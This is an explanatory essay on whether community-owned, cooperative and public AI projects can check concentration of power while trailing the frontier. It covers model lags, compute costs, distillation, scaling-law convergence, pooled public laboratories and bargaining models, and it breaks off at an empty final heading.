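# Whether community-owned AI can check concentration of power if it never reaches the frontier

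## What community-owned AI is and what it would mean to check power

Community-owned AI is AI whose models, data, computers or services are owned by, or accountable to, their users, their workers or a defined community rather than outside investors. The label covers very different projects. Members of a US cooperative pay monthly dues for a shared chatbot. Swiss public institutions trained a language model and gave it away. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

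Projects like these generally trail the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. A handful of companies control the frontier. The question is whether AI that never reaches it can still check those companies' power.

People who think community-owned AI can check power without reaching the frontier argue that a weaker system still gives its users an alternative to the big firms, and gives everyone a standard for judging those firms' prices and conduct. They also argue that most work does not need the best model, so its owner cannot dictate terms to everybody. Skeptics hold that the power worth worrying about comes from abilities nobody else has, which a trailing system does not provide. They add that community projects mostly rent their machines and download their models from companies, and so depend on the industry they hope to restrain.

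### How a model is made and run

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces from any input text. BLOOM, which an open scientific collaboration called BigScience built on a French public supercomputer, has 176 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes.

Training sets the model's weights. A program has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that training a modern model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. A further stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into a usable assistant, often using feedback from users, which companies tend to keep to themselves. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Compute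 is the chips and data-centre capacity that training and inference use.

Whoever trains a model pays a huge bill before the first user arrives, while the cost of inference rises with use, so a small group can start small. Nathan Schneider, the academic who founded the chatbot cooperative mentioned above, chose inference for this reason, as he explains in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (2026). Tan and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that inference at scale needs constant access to chips, software to distribute the work, and people to manage the costs, and that a set of published weights is "inert" without all of these. The two claims are compatible because an inference service is cheap to start but expensive to run at scale.

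### Who decides, and who can download

Community-owned AI takes several legal and political forms. One is the cooperative, which its members own and control with one vote each. The International Cooperative Alliance's *Cooperative identity, values & principles* gives the standard definition, a "jointly-owned and democratically-controlled enterprise", and allows outside capital only on terms that leave the members in control. The Alliance's draft *Revised Statement on the Cooperative Identity* (2026) keeps the same definition.

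Commons-governed AI is a looser term. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies it where a defined community pools some of what AI needs (data, compute, models, benchmarks or energy) and sets its own rules for access, contribution and benefit. The idea comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed for generations. She distinguished a commons, which has members and rules, from open access, where anyone can take what they like.

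Public AI is AI that public institutions, or non-profits with a public mandate, build or run for general access. Tan and colleagues set four requirements for it: public money for inference and post-training as well as pre-training, access for everyone, hosts that are accountable to the public, and commitments to openness from private firms.

All of these are claims about ownership or governance, meaning who decides, which is a separate matter from openness. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whoever made it, but the publisher need not disclose anything else. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The AI Alliance writes in *Project Tapestry* (2026) that most of the world downloads these models, and "almost no one shapes the process."

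Openness and community ownership can each exist without the other. A company can publish a model's weights without consulting anyone. A community can also own a resource and choose not to open it, as with the Māori licence. Garrido-Merchán defends such restrictions on the grounds that fully open data can still violate the authority of the people it describes.

### Four hard cases

The chatbot cooperative, called the Inference Cooperative, is fairly described as a community-governed service that relies on a model and computers from other organizations. Its members can adopt binding policies and dismiss the general manager, who is Schneider, and every member gets a seat in governance whatever dues they pay. According to the cooperative's *Models* page, the default model comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek and runs on machines belonging to an outside host, GreenPT. The cooperative's legal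 home is its fiscal sponsor, the nonprofit Metagov. Schneider calls the cooperative "functionally" member-governed, a qualification that matters because the Alliance's definition requires joint ownership as well as democratic control.

Public institutions trained Apertus, the Swiss model, on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code, so it is far more open than anything DeepSeek has released. But it has no members, and its users have no vote on the next version. It is public AI, and it counts as community-owned only if the state stands in for the community. Garrido-Merchán finds the same gap in the United States' National AI Research Resource, a public pool of compute for researchers, where administrators decide who is eligible and how much each gets. Like community-owned AI, public AI takes outside investors out of the decision, so it is still relevant to the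 question of power, but evidence about Apertus is poor evidence about member control. Even a single organisation can be labelled in different ways. Public AI, a group that runs an access point for Apertus and similar models, calls itself a nonprofit, while Schneider calls its service a consumer co-op.

If volunteers train a model on chips that a company has lent them for free, the model belongs to them. They choose the data, write the code and publish the weights, and the lender cannot take the finished file back. But the lender can refuse to lend chips for the next one. A similar arrangement already exists for inference. Public AI's service runs on donated compute, and its partners include Intel and Amazon Web Services. The volunteer groups EleutherAI and LAION have trained models on public supercomputers, where the donor is a state instead of a company. Garrido-Merchán argues that a community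 that pools only one of the things AI needs remains exposed on the others. Members could avoid depending on a donor for compute by supplying the machines themselves. Graze, which has launched an experiment in pooling idle home computers, hopes for a network that no single institution could switch off. It has one exchange running, and its developers warn people not to trust it with confidential work.

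Free open-weight models from companies, such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models, cause the most confusion, but they are clearly not community-owned. Their makers decide what to publish and when to stop. Scientific American reports that OpenAI and Google offer open-weight models while keeping their most capable systems for services they control. Yet when people use "open" AI, they mostly use company models. In late January 2026, Tan and colleagues counted about 6 million monthly downloads for one version of Llama, against 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 170,000 for a model in the non-profit OLMo family. LAION is the exception, with 14 million for a model that links sound to text. The wide use of open-weight models is therefore mostly the result of companies' work rather than community-owned AI.

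In each of these cases, whether the system is community-owned depends on which part one considers, so it is safer to apply the term to a service, a model or a data centre than to a whole project.

### What power is, and where it can concentrate

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship could carry out their will despite resistance. Power concentrates when a few actors hold a growing share of that ability.

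Their main concern is an extreme concentration of power with three components: AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire a great deal of power, the holders use it to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. All three must be present, so the definition excludes a company with a dominant model that disempowers nobody, as well as an abusive monopoly that voters or rivals can still break up.

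Acquisition of power can come through software, if one laboratory pulls ahead, or through hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. A developer can also acquire power while sharing its systems widely, if it still captures almost all the economic benefit. Disempowerment may be political, economic, military or a matter of what people are able to know. Entrenchment has several possible causes, and two of them bear directly on community-owned AI. One is technological dependency, where a society cannot do without certain AI systems, perhaps because the alternatives have disappeared. An independent service that stays in business helps counter this, even if it is mediocre. The other, which a mediocre service does nothing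 to prevent, is "entrenched superiority", where a lead in capability reinforces itself until no rival can challenge it.

It also matters what has become concentrated. Barnett, in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separates three things that people often confuse: the development of cutting-edge models, the provision of AI services, and control over what the systems do. A few firms might develop all the best models and license them to hundreds of hosts, or a few hosts might serve everyone while billions of users decide which tasks the systems carry out. Barnett judged that development was becoming concentrated and that provision was probably consolidating, while control remained fairly diffuse.

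Under this scheme, the Inference Cooperative gives its members a say over how they get AI and what they do with it, but DeepSeek still develops the model. Apertus adds a developer, but one well short of the frontier, so frontier development stays about as concentrated as before. A project can therefore achieve all its own goals without reducing the concentration that most worries Stead and Hobbs.

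One reader of Barnett's post objected that the three are linked. Whoever controls development or provision can cut everyone else off, so diffuse control lasts only as long as they allow it. Barnett replied that hosts depend on customers' revenue, much as Amazon depends on the people who rent its servers, and that contracts and law could protect users as they protect people with bank accounts. The revenue argument assumes, though Barnett does not spell this out, that customers would really leave, and that depends largely on whether they have a tolerable alternative. Open weights also make hosts less dependent on developers, but only for models already published. DeepSeek cannot delete a model from GreenPT's servers, though it can stop publishing new ones.

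### Three strengths of check

A check on power is anything that prevents or limits the use of concentrated power, or makes it reversible. These three require different amounts of capability.

- Preventing a concentration means stopping an actor from acquiring the power at all. If the power comes from a lead in capability, then somebody has to be close enough to deny the lead, or has to hold power of another kind, such as the authority to pass a law.
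- Limiting what the holder can do accepts that the concentration exists and makes it less useful. A university that could move its students to another service may be able to refuse a clause about their data. The alternative has to be good enough for the students' work, which is a much lower bar than the frontier.
- Keeping recovery possible means that people can still undo the arrangement later. It requires trained staff, working machines, usable models and data that have not been lost. A service with few users can help here, provided that the holder of power cannot shut it down in the meantime.

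These three ways of checking power roughly match the components of extreme concentration: prevention acts on acquisition, limitation on disempowerment, and recovery on entrenchment. Arguments about whether community-owned AI "works" often go wrong because one side means prevention and the other means a modest limit on a supplier.

### The sceptical argument

The case against can be put in three steps:

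1. Shaping outcomes against the resistance of those who control the frontier requires frontier capability.
2. Frontier capability requires compute that community-owned projects do not have.
3. So community-owned projects cannot shape those outcomes.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a critic has to reject one of them.

The best reason to believe premise 1 is that a lead in AI could become entrenched. Stead and Hobbs observe that rival firms and countries have often forced changes of leadership, and a self-reinforcing lead in AI could end that. In *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, Schneider proposes that universities jointly run a service on open-weight models, with no pre-training, and argues that such models will meet the great majority of students' and researchers' needs. That is plausible, but it shows only that a trailing model is useful. The service would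 check power only if universities got better terms because they could leave their supplier, or if enough institutions left to hurt it. A trailing model that is good enough for coursework may also not be good enough for cyberattack or military planning. Premise 1 looks too strong as a claim about every outcome, but it may well be true of some of the most important ones.

Premise 2 has more support. *Cooperative AI?* is sympathetic to cooperatives but concedes that the industry's demand for resources "effectively" bars them from taking part. Garrido-Merchán identifies compute as the point where an otherwise well-run commons is most vulnerable. Public money has not removed the problem. Tan and colleagues describe European projects that split their limited resources by building models for particular languages, which left no project with enough compute for a frontier model.

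The same paper gives the best counterexample to premise 2. Volunteer groups, including LAION, built image and sound models that matched or beat comparable closed models at the time of release. They used public supercomputers, and their models were much smaller than today's frontier language models, so the premise has been false in particular niches but not in general. The AI Alliance wants to challenge it directly by having many organisations train frontier models together while each keeps local control, but Project Tapestry has launched without yet producing a model.

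A cooperative can also get around premise 2 by letting someone else pay for the training. If it downloads a Chinese company's weights, it gets a model only months behind the frontier (Mozilla puts the lag of the best open-weight models at about four months) without buying any training chips. But the company developed that capability, and the cooperative's access to the next model depends on whether the company keeps publishing its weights.

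Even if both premises hold, step 3 rules out less than it seems to. Weber defines power in terms of carrying out one's own will despite resistance, and a check only has to supply some of that resistance. The university that refuses a data clause has no influence over how OpenAI trains its next model, but it still denies OpenAI something it wanted.

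## How far behind community-owned AI is, and whether the gap can close

A public body that trains its own model is usually well over a year behind the frontier, much further behind than a cooperative that downloads a company's weights.

Several measures of the gap can give different answers. Lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and a trailing model matching it. A score difference compares the best models of each kind on the same day. The cost of a fixed capability is the price of training or running a model that can do a particular job, regardless of who did it first. If the frontier starts improving twice as fast and a trailing developer stays four months behind, the lag stays the same but the score difference doubles. Meanwhile, the cost of last year's capabilities may be falling for everybody. Cost matters most to a school choosing a homework assistant, while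 lag matters most to a government worried about a capability that only one company has.

### Open-weight models from companies

In December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Sebastian Raschka calculated this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using scores from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The average score difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a difference of 7 points.

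The gap between open-weight and closed models on Artificial Analysis's index narrowed during 2026. At the end of April, the best open-weight models scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 later scored 57, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the same index to calculate how much earlier a closed model had reached the score of each record-setting open model. That lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months.

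These figures probably understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train towards questions they can see. The lag also differs by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The lag has been longer in the past. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months, while its *Kimi K3* puts the current gap at perhaps three to five months.

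Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make the most optimistic case in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The time roughly halved with every era. OpenAI's o1-preview began the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and a DeepSeek model matched it after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents that carry out long tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed GPT-5.2 in six.

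This method measures catch-up to a fixed target, though. By the time an open model passes the model that opened an era, the frontier has moved on, so halving the catch-up time does not halve the distance to the frontier. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of benchmarks. Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

All of these estimates count from the date a closed model goes on sale, but its developer has had it for longer. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable, assuming that Mythos was finished in mid-February. With that delay, a cooperative whose model is three months behind the products on sale would be nearly seven months behind what the company's own staff can use. A company might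 also never release its best model, and then outsiders cannot measure the gap at all. The published lags are therefore lower bounds, and the unmeasured part matters most for the kinds of power that depend on having an ability nobody else has.

Companies built every model mentioned so far, so the short lags are the companies' achievement. The lags show how good a model a community can borrow.

### Models from public bodies and non-profits

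Publicly built models have trailed from the start. BLOOM, released in 2022, was almost exactly the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier.

The leading examples today are Apertus, from two Swiss universities (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and the national supercomputing centre, and Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares both with open-weight models from companies. The table gives percentages for the larger Apertus model, Olmo, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, all with extended reasoning switched off. The number of weights, in billions, is in brackets.

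| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70) | Olmo 3.1 (32) | Gemma 4 (31) | Qwen3.5 (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 76.5 | 80.1 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
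| SwitzerlandQA (Swiss knowledge) | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Gemma and Qwen are small models that companies give away, not frontier models, and they beat Apertus on every line of the table with fewer than half the weights. The GPQA result is the worst, since the test offers four answers to each question and guessing would score 25%. The Swiss AI Initiative, which develops Apertus, advertises it as competitive with top open models of the same size, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the 70-billion-weight model trails the strongest open-weight models on most measures. Meta's Llama 3.3, which has the same number of weights and came out in December 2024, beats it on 17 of the 19 tests they report. Apertus 1.5 appeared in July 2026, so it was more than a year and a half behind a free company model that was not at the frontier either.

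A public body can still lead where companies have not tried very hard. The smaller Apertus, with 8 billion weights, follows instructions better than any other model of its class that Xu and colleagues tested, including Alibaba's. In Polish speech recognition it got 44% of words wrong, which is poor, but three audio models from Alibaba and Moonshot got between 65% and 99% wrong.

Olmo does much better than Apertus at mathematics. With extended reasoning, Olmo 3.1 solved 80.0% of the problems from a 2024 US mathematics competition, and Apertus 1.5 solved 27.9%. DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model that unsettled stock markets in January 2025, had scored 79.8% on a test from the same competition, so a non-profit matched R1 in mathematics within about a year. Olmo did not match R1 in general. It scored 39.7% on GPQA and R1 scored 71.5%, though the two scores may come from slightly different versions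 of the test.

A lack of compute does not explain the gap very well. A common approximation is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). The first 70-billion-weight Apertus model, released in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1. The Swiss team therefore used roughly one and a half times as much arithmetic in its main training run as DeepSeek-R1 took, but its model came out eight months later and was much weaker.

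Some of that was a deliberate choice. The Apertus team trains only on openly available data, removes websites from its data (including older collections) if their owners have opted out, and covers more than 1,000 languages. DeepSeek was also early to work out how to train models to reason. For a public body trying to match last year's company models, know-how and data may well be scarcer than chips. The same doesn't hold for matching the current frontier, which requires much larger training runs.

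Xu and colleagues also disclose what Apertus 1.5 took to build, which few companies do. The main training runs used about 2 million GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on a public supercomputer called Alps, and the whole project received 9 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, which is not a figure from the project, those 9 million hours would cost $18 million to $27 million. The team had to share Alps, and for about two weeks in the middle of the project another job needed the whole machine, so training continued only on nights and weekends when there was room.

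None of this compares a public model with a frontier company's product. The best evidence for that comparison comes from a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich. Its developer, the Swiss firm Liip, runs one version on Apertus and another on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that automatic scoring rated 59% of Apertus's answers to real users' questions as good, compared with 87% of Luna's. The gap was smaller when one person put the same 20 questions to both. Luna did better on six, Apertus on two, and they tied on 12.

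The two versions were not tested under the same conditions. Apertus cost about four times as much per token, so Liip gave it half as much source text, and the versions used different search components. Apertus might have done better with the same setup, but the price difference still matters because a city pays more for answers of a given quality from the public model. The test also gives a rough idea of the lag. The OpenAI version used to run on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from July 2024, and 70% of its answers were good. Two years later, Apertus 1.5 had still not reached that level, although the users' questions were different. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) similarly finds, across a wider set of uses, that weaknesses on key tasks still limit how well the model competes, although people have downloaded it more than four million times.

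### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two well-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI's essay examines three ways companies in that position might make up the difference by using compute more efficiently: inventing better methods, copying the frontier companies' methods, and training on the output of those companies' models. To close the gap, any of these would have to help poorer developers much more than richer ones, because an improvement that helps both equally leaves the gap at tenfold.

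Inventing is the only route that could take a trailing developer past the frontier. Scarcity encourages thrift, and DeepSeek has produced several widely admired methods for saving compute. A company with enormous training runs may also avoid risky ideas because a failed run costs it so much. But Epoch AI thinks this route probably favours richer developers. It points out that researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and that most of the compute AI companies buy goes on experiments. Some inventions also bring bigger gains in larger runs. Higher pay attracts talent too, and junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

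Developers do copy each other's advances. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some of them with several times less compute. But a developer who learns of a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the frontier advances in the meantime. Copying also hasn't removed the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on them than on final training runs.

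Frontier developers can also learn from community-owned projects. The more a developer publishes, the easier it is to copy, and the Apertus team publishes nearly everything. OpenAI can read the Swiss team's training recipe without revealing its own.

Training on a stronger model's output, loosely called distillation, does the most to narrow the gap. The trailing developer asks the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of DeepSeek-R1's ability on to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cut the compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on one mathematics test, but only several-fold on GPQA. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of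 the training tokens. Its makers combined distillation with other methods, so distillation contributed at most a factor of six to that saving.

The method has limits:

- Small models cannot absorb everything. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a distilled version with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.
- Distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts.
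- Frontier companies can withhold their best models, or sell them only to selected customers.
- Reasoning in many different settings seems to require reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on its own attempts. That takes infrastructure and compute of its own.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. A public project that leaves out restrictively licensed data on principle, as Apertus does, can hardly train on a company's answers without permission, which is a further obstacle to catching up. It can still learn from open-weight models, but those are already behind the frontier.

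Epoch AI concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but probably does not close it, and that the other routes add little. It does not rule out a surprise, such as another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. It also expects the lag of open-weight models to depend on whether the companies that make them keep publishing them. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, Meta has gone back and forth, and Baidu has opened its models.

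### Whether more compute will stop mattering

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, argues that the gap will eventually close without any special effort by the poorer side. A "meek" model is one whose developer has a small, fixed budget. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises the paper in *AI* (2026).

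The argument rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A simple one is

L(C) = E + k · C^(−γ)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable, and k is a constant. The second term is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The exponent γ sets how quickly it falls as compute grows.

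If γ is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Another tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. If γ is 0.15, the first tenfold increase removes 29%. In both cases, each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by a smaller amount.

In the MIT model, two developers start with $1,000 each and train on the same kind of data. One keeps the same budget, while the other's grows 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from better chips, which double the computing power a dollar buys about every two years, and from better algorithms, which double the effective value of compute about every eight months. Together, these gains increase the effective compute of the developer with the fixed budget about fourfold a year, while the other developer's grows about 14-fold. The richer developer pulls ahead at first,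 but the difference in their models' performance later shrinks because both have less reducible loss left, which is the error that more compute can remove.

How long the gap takes to close depends heavily on the exponent. After t years the difference, as a share of the reducible loss at the start, is 4^(−γt) − 14.4^(−γt). It peaks at about 24% whatever the exponent. With γ at 0.15 the peak comes after a little more than three years, but with γ at 0.05 it takes about ten, and the difference then takes nearly another two decades to fall to half its peak. With a low exponent, a compute advantage reduces loss only a little, but the gap also closes very slowly. A gap that closes in thirty years is little reassurance if AI could transform the economy or the military balance within ten.

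The MIT group also has some empirical support. Among commercial models with a fixed inference budget, scores have been converging quickly, though the group calls the data suggestive and sparse. The researchers acknowledge that convergence on a benchmark can be an illusion, since no model can score above 100%. They respond that as the models' losses approach each other, a user needs to see more and more text to tell which model produced it.

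However, models with similar loss can differ greatly in usefulness. If a single mistake ruins a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes it 61% of the time. A difference that is hard to notice in a paragraph of text can therefore decide whether an agent is worth using. The MIT researchers concede that a small edge can also have large effects in contests, although they suggest that returns may diminish there too as the players approach perfect play.

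The model also compares training budgets, but developers need compute for much else. The main runs for Apertus 1.5 took less than a quarter of the project's GPU-hours, and the rest had to cover work such as post-training, tests and trial runs. A meek developer has to pay for that work too. The MIT group argues that inference also has diminishing returns. That may be true of running one model for longer on one question, but it is much less true of running more copies. A company with ten times the chips can serve ten times as many customers or run ten times as many agents.

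The assumption most likely to fail is that algorithmic progress helps everybody equally. Frontier companies can use their best models to speed up their own research, and they can run more copies of them than anyone else. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies reinforcement learning on feedback from a company's own users as another private source of progress. A community project with few users has little such feedback to learn from. The MIT researchers are unsure whether their model holds once AI systems learn from synthetic or specially chosen data instead of imitating human text, and developers already train systems that way.

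The meek models argument is much stronger when applied to the cost of a fixed capability. If the effective compute a dollar buys quadruples each year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $6 million in two years. Public bodies can therefore expect to afford today's abilities fairly soon, which would benefit schools and city chatbots even if no one catches up with the frontier.

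### Pooling public compute

The more ambitious answer is for governments to build a frontier laboratory together. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (also carried by the Taipei Times in October 2025), Taylor and Tan call for an "Airbus for AI", a joint public-private laboratory that would pretrain a family of open-source models and release them free as infrastructure. The proposal is modelled on the European aircraft maker that several governments created in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. The partners would be middle powers, meaning countries with money and talent but without the AI industry of the United States or China. Taylor and Tan think better distribution of existing public models is not enough. They also want middle powers to close the capability gap, which they argue takes coordination on energy, compute, data and talent.

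The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a similar plan. Ultimate control would rest with the member countries, starting with the European Union and its closest neighbours, along with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. This would be public AI, and ordinary users would influence it only through their governments.

*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that Europe and other willing countries could combine enough existing and planned compute to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take significantly more investment. Its assessment of the available talent is also optimistic. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but that includes people who left for American companies. A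 public laboratory would have to persuade them to come back, probably for less money.

Apertus 1.5, a public project, could use at most about 600 nodes of Alps, or 2,400 chips. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to soon have single data centres that hold millions of chips and cost tens of billions of dollars each. A site with one million chips could supply the Apertus 1.5 project's entire 9 million GPU-hours in nine hours. Governments would have to pool about 40 reservations the size of Apertus 1.5's to reach 100,000 chips. They would still have only a tenth as many chips as that one site, and Epoch AI doubts that a developer can overcome a tenfold disadvantage.

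A tenth of such a site would cost billions of dollars, and the frontier companies and their suppliers are spending far more than the price of one site. Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, as Fortune reported that October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. A consortium that raised, say, $10 billion would have less than 5% of that amount, though not all of Amazon's spending is for AI. A group of rich countries could raise $10 billion, but no public AI project has come close to a commitment of that size.

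Money may not be enough either. Leicht observes in *The Moonshot* that even companies close to the frontier are struggling. Elon Musk's xAI now rents out compute to Anthropic, and Meta's laboratory has been caught up in internal conflict. Leicht thinks these firms see no business case for being second-best. A public laboratory would not need the same kind of business case, because governments could decide that independence was worth paying for, but it would still need income. Unlike Airbus, which sells aircraft, a laboratory that gives its models away has nothing comparable to sell. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that governments could bind themselves to buy from one another's suppliers, which would guarantee customers and revenue.

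The comparison with Airbus is weakest on timing. An aircraft design can sell for decades, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the present era, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A one-off grant might buy a model close to the frontier at release, but that model would start to fall behind within weeks, and the governments would need to have already paid for the next one to keep up.

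## Whether a weaker alternative gives users bargaining power

A buyer's outside option is the best result it can get by walking away from a negotiation. For a university renewing its contract with OpenAI, that might be using a cooperative's open-weight model, a few months behind the frontier. Whether this option helps the university get a better contract depends on how much the option is worth to the university and on how the negotiation works. Economists have two standard models of bargaining, and they predict different effects.

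### Nash bargaining and the outside-option principle

John Nash proposed the older model in 1950. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that point. When the two sides are dividing money, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever is left. If the alternative sets the buyer's disagreement payoff, any improvement in the alternative gets the buyer a better price.

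The other model describes the negotiation step by step. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys games in which two sides take turns making offers and both lose from delay. If they are equally patient and can reply quickly, they split the gains about equally. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton added the right to take an outside option after refusing an offer, instead of making a counter-offer. They found that this right changes the outcome only if the outside option is better than the deal the two sides would have reached anyway, a result called the outside-option principle. A threat to leave for something worse has no effect because the other side knows it is a bluff.

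Suppose the frontier service is worth 100 to a buyer and costs the seller 20 to provide, so a deal creates 80 in value for them to divide. A community-owned alternative is worth 45 to the buyer after running costs and switching costs (what the buyer loses in money, time and quality by changing supplier).

With no alternative, both models split the 80 equally. The price is 60, and each side gains 40.

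In Nash's model, the buyer starts from 45, which leaves 35 to divide. The buyer gets half of that, 17.5, for a total of 62.5, which corresponds to a price of 37.5.

Under the outside-option principle, the buyer compares the 45 it would get by leaving with the 40 it would get by staying. Since leaving is better, the seller has to match it by cutting the price to 55. The price falls no further, because the buyer then no longer gains by leaving.

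Now suppose the frontier improves until it is worth 200 to the buyer, while the alternative stays at 45. A deal creates 180, so an even split gives the buyer 90. That is more than the alternative is worth, so under the outside-option principle the alternative no longer affects the price, which is 110. In Nash's model it still lowers the price by 22.5, as before.

If V is the value of the frontier service, c the seller's cost and a the value of the alternative, the prices are

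Nash: p = (V + c − a) / 2

Outside-option principle: p = (V + c) / 2 or V − a, whichever is lower

as long as a is less than V − c, so that there is still a deal worth making.

| Frontier's value to the buyer | Value of the alternative | Nash price | Price under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 35 | 42.5 | 60 |
| 100 | 45 | 37.5 | 55 |
| 200 | none | 110 | 110 |
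| 200 | 45 | 87.5 | 110 |
| 200 | 95 | 62.5 | 105 |

Both formulas depend on the gap in value to a particular buyer, not on the lag in months. A buyer who needs lectures transcribed may lose almost nothing by using a model that is 18 months behind, while a model that is three months behind may be useless for a job that only became possible two months ago. Under the outside-option principle, the alternative has to be worth more than half of what a deal creates, so it must gain 50 in value for every 100 that the frontier gains just to keep up, which a constant lag doesn't guarantee.

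### When each model applies

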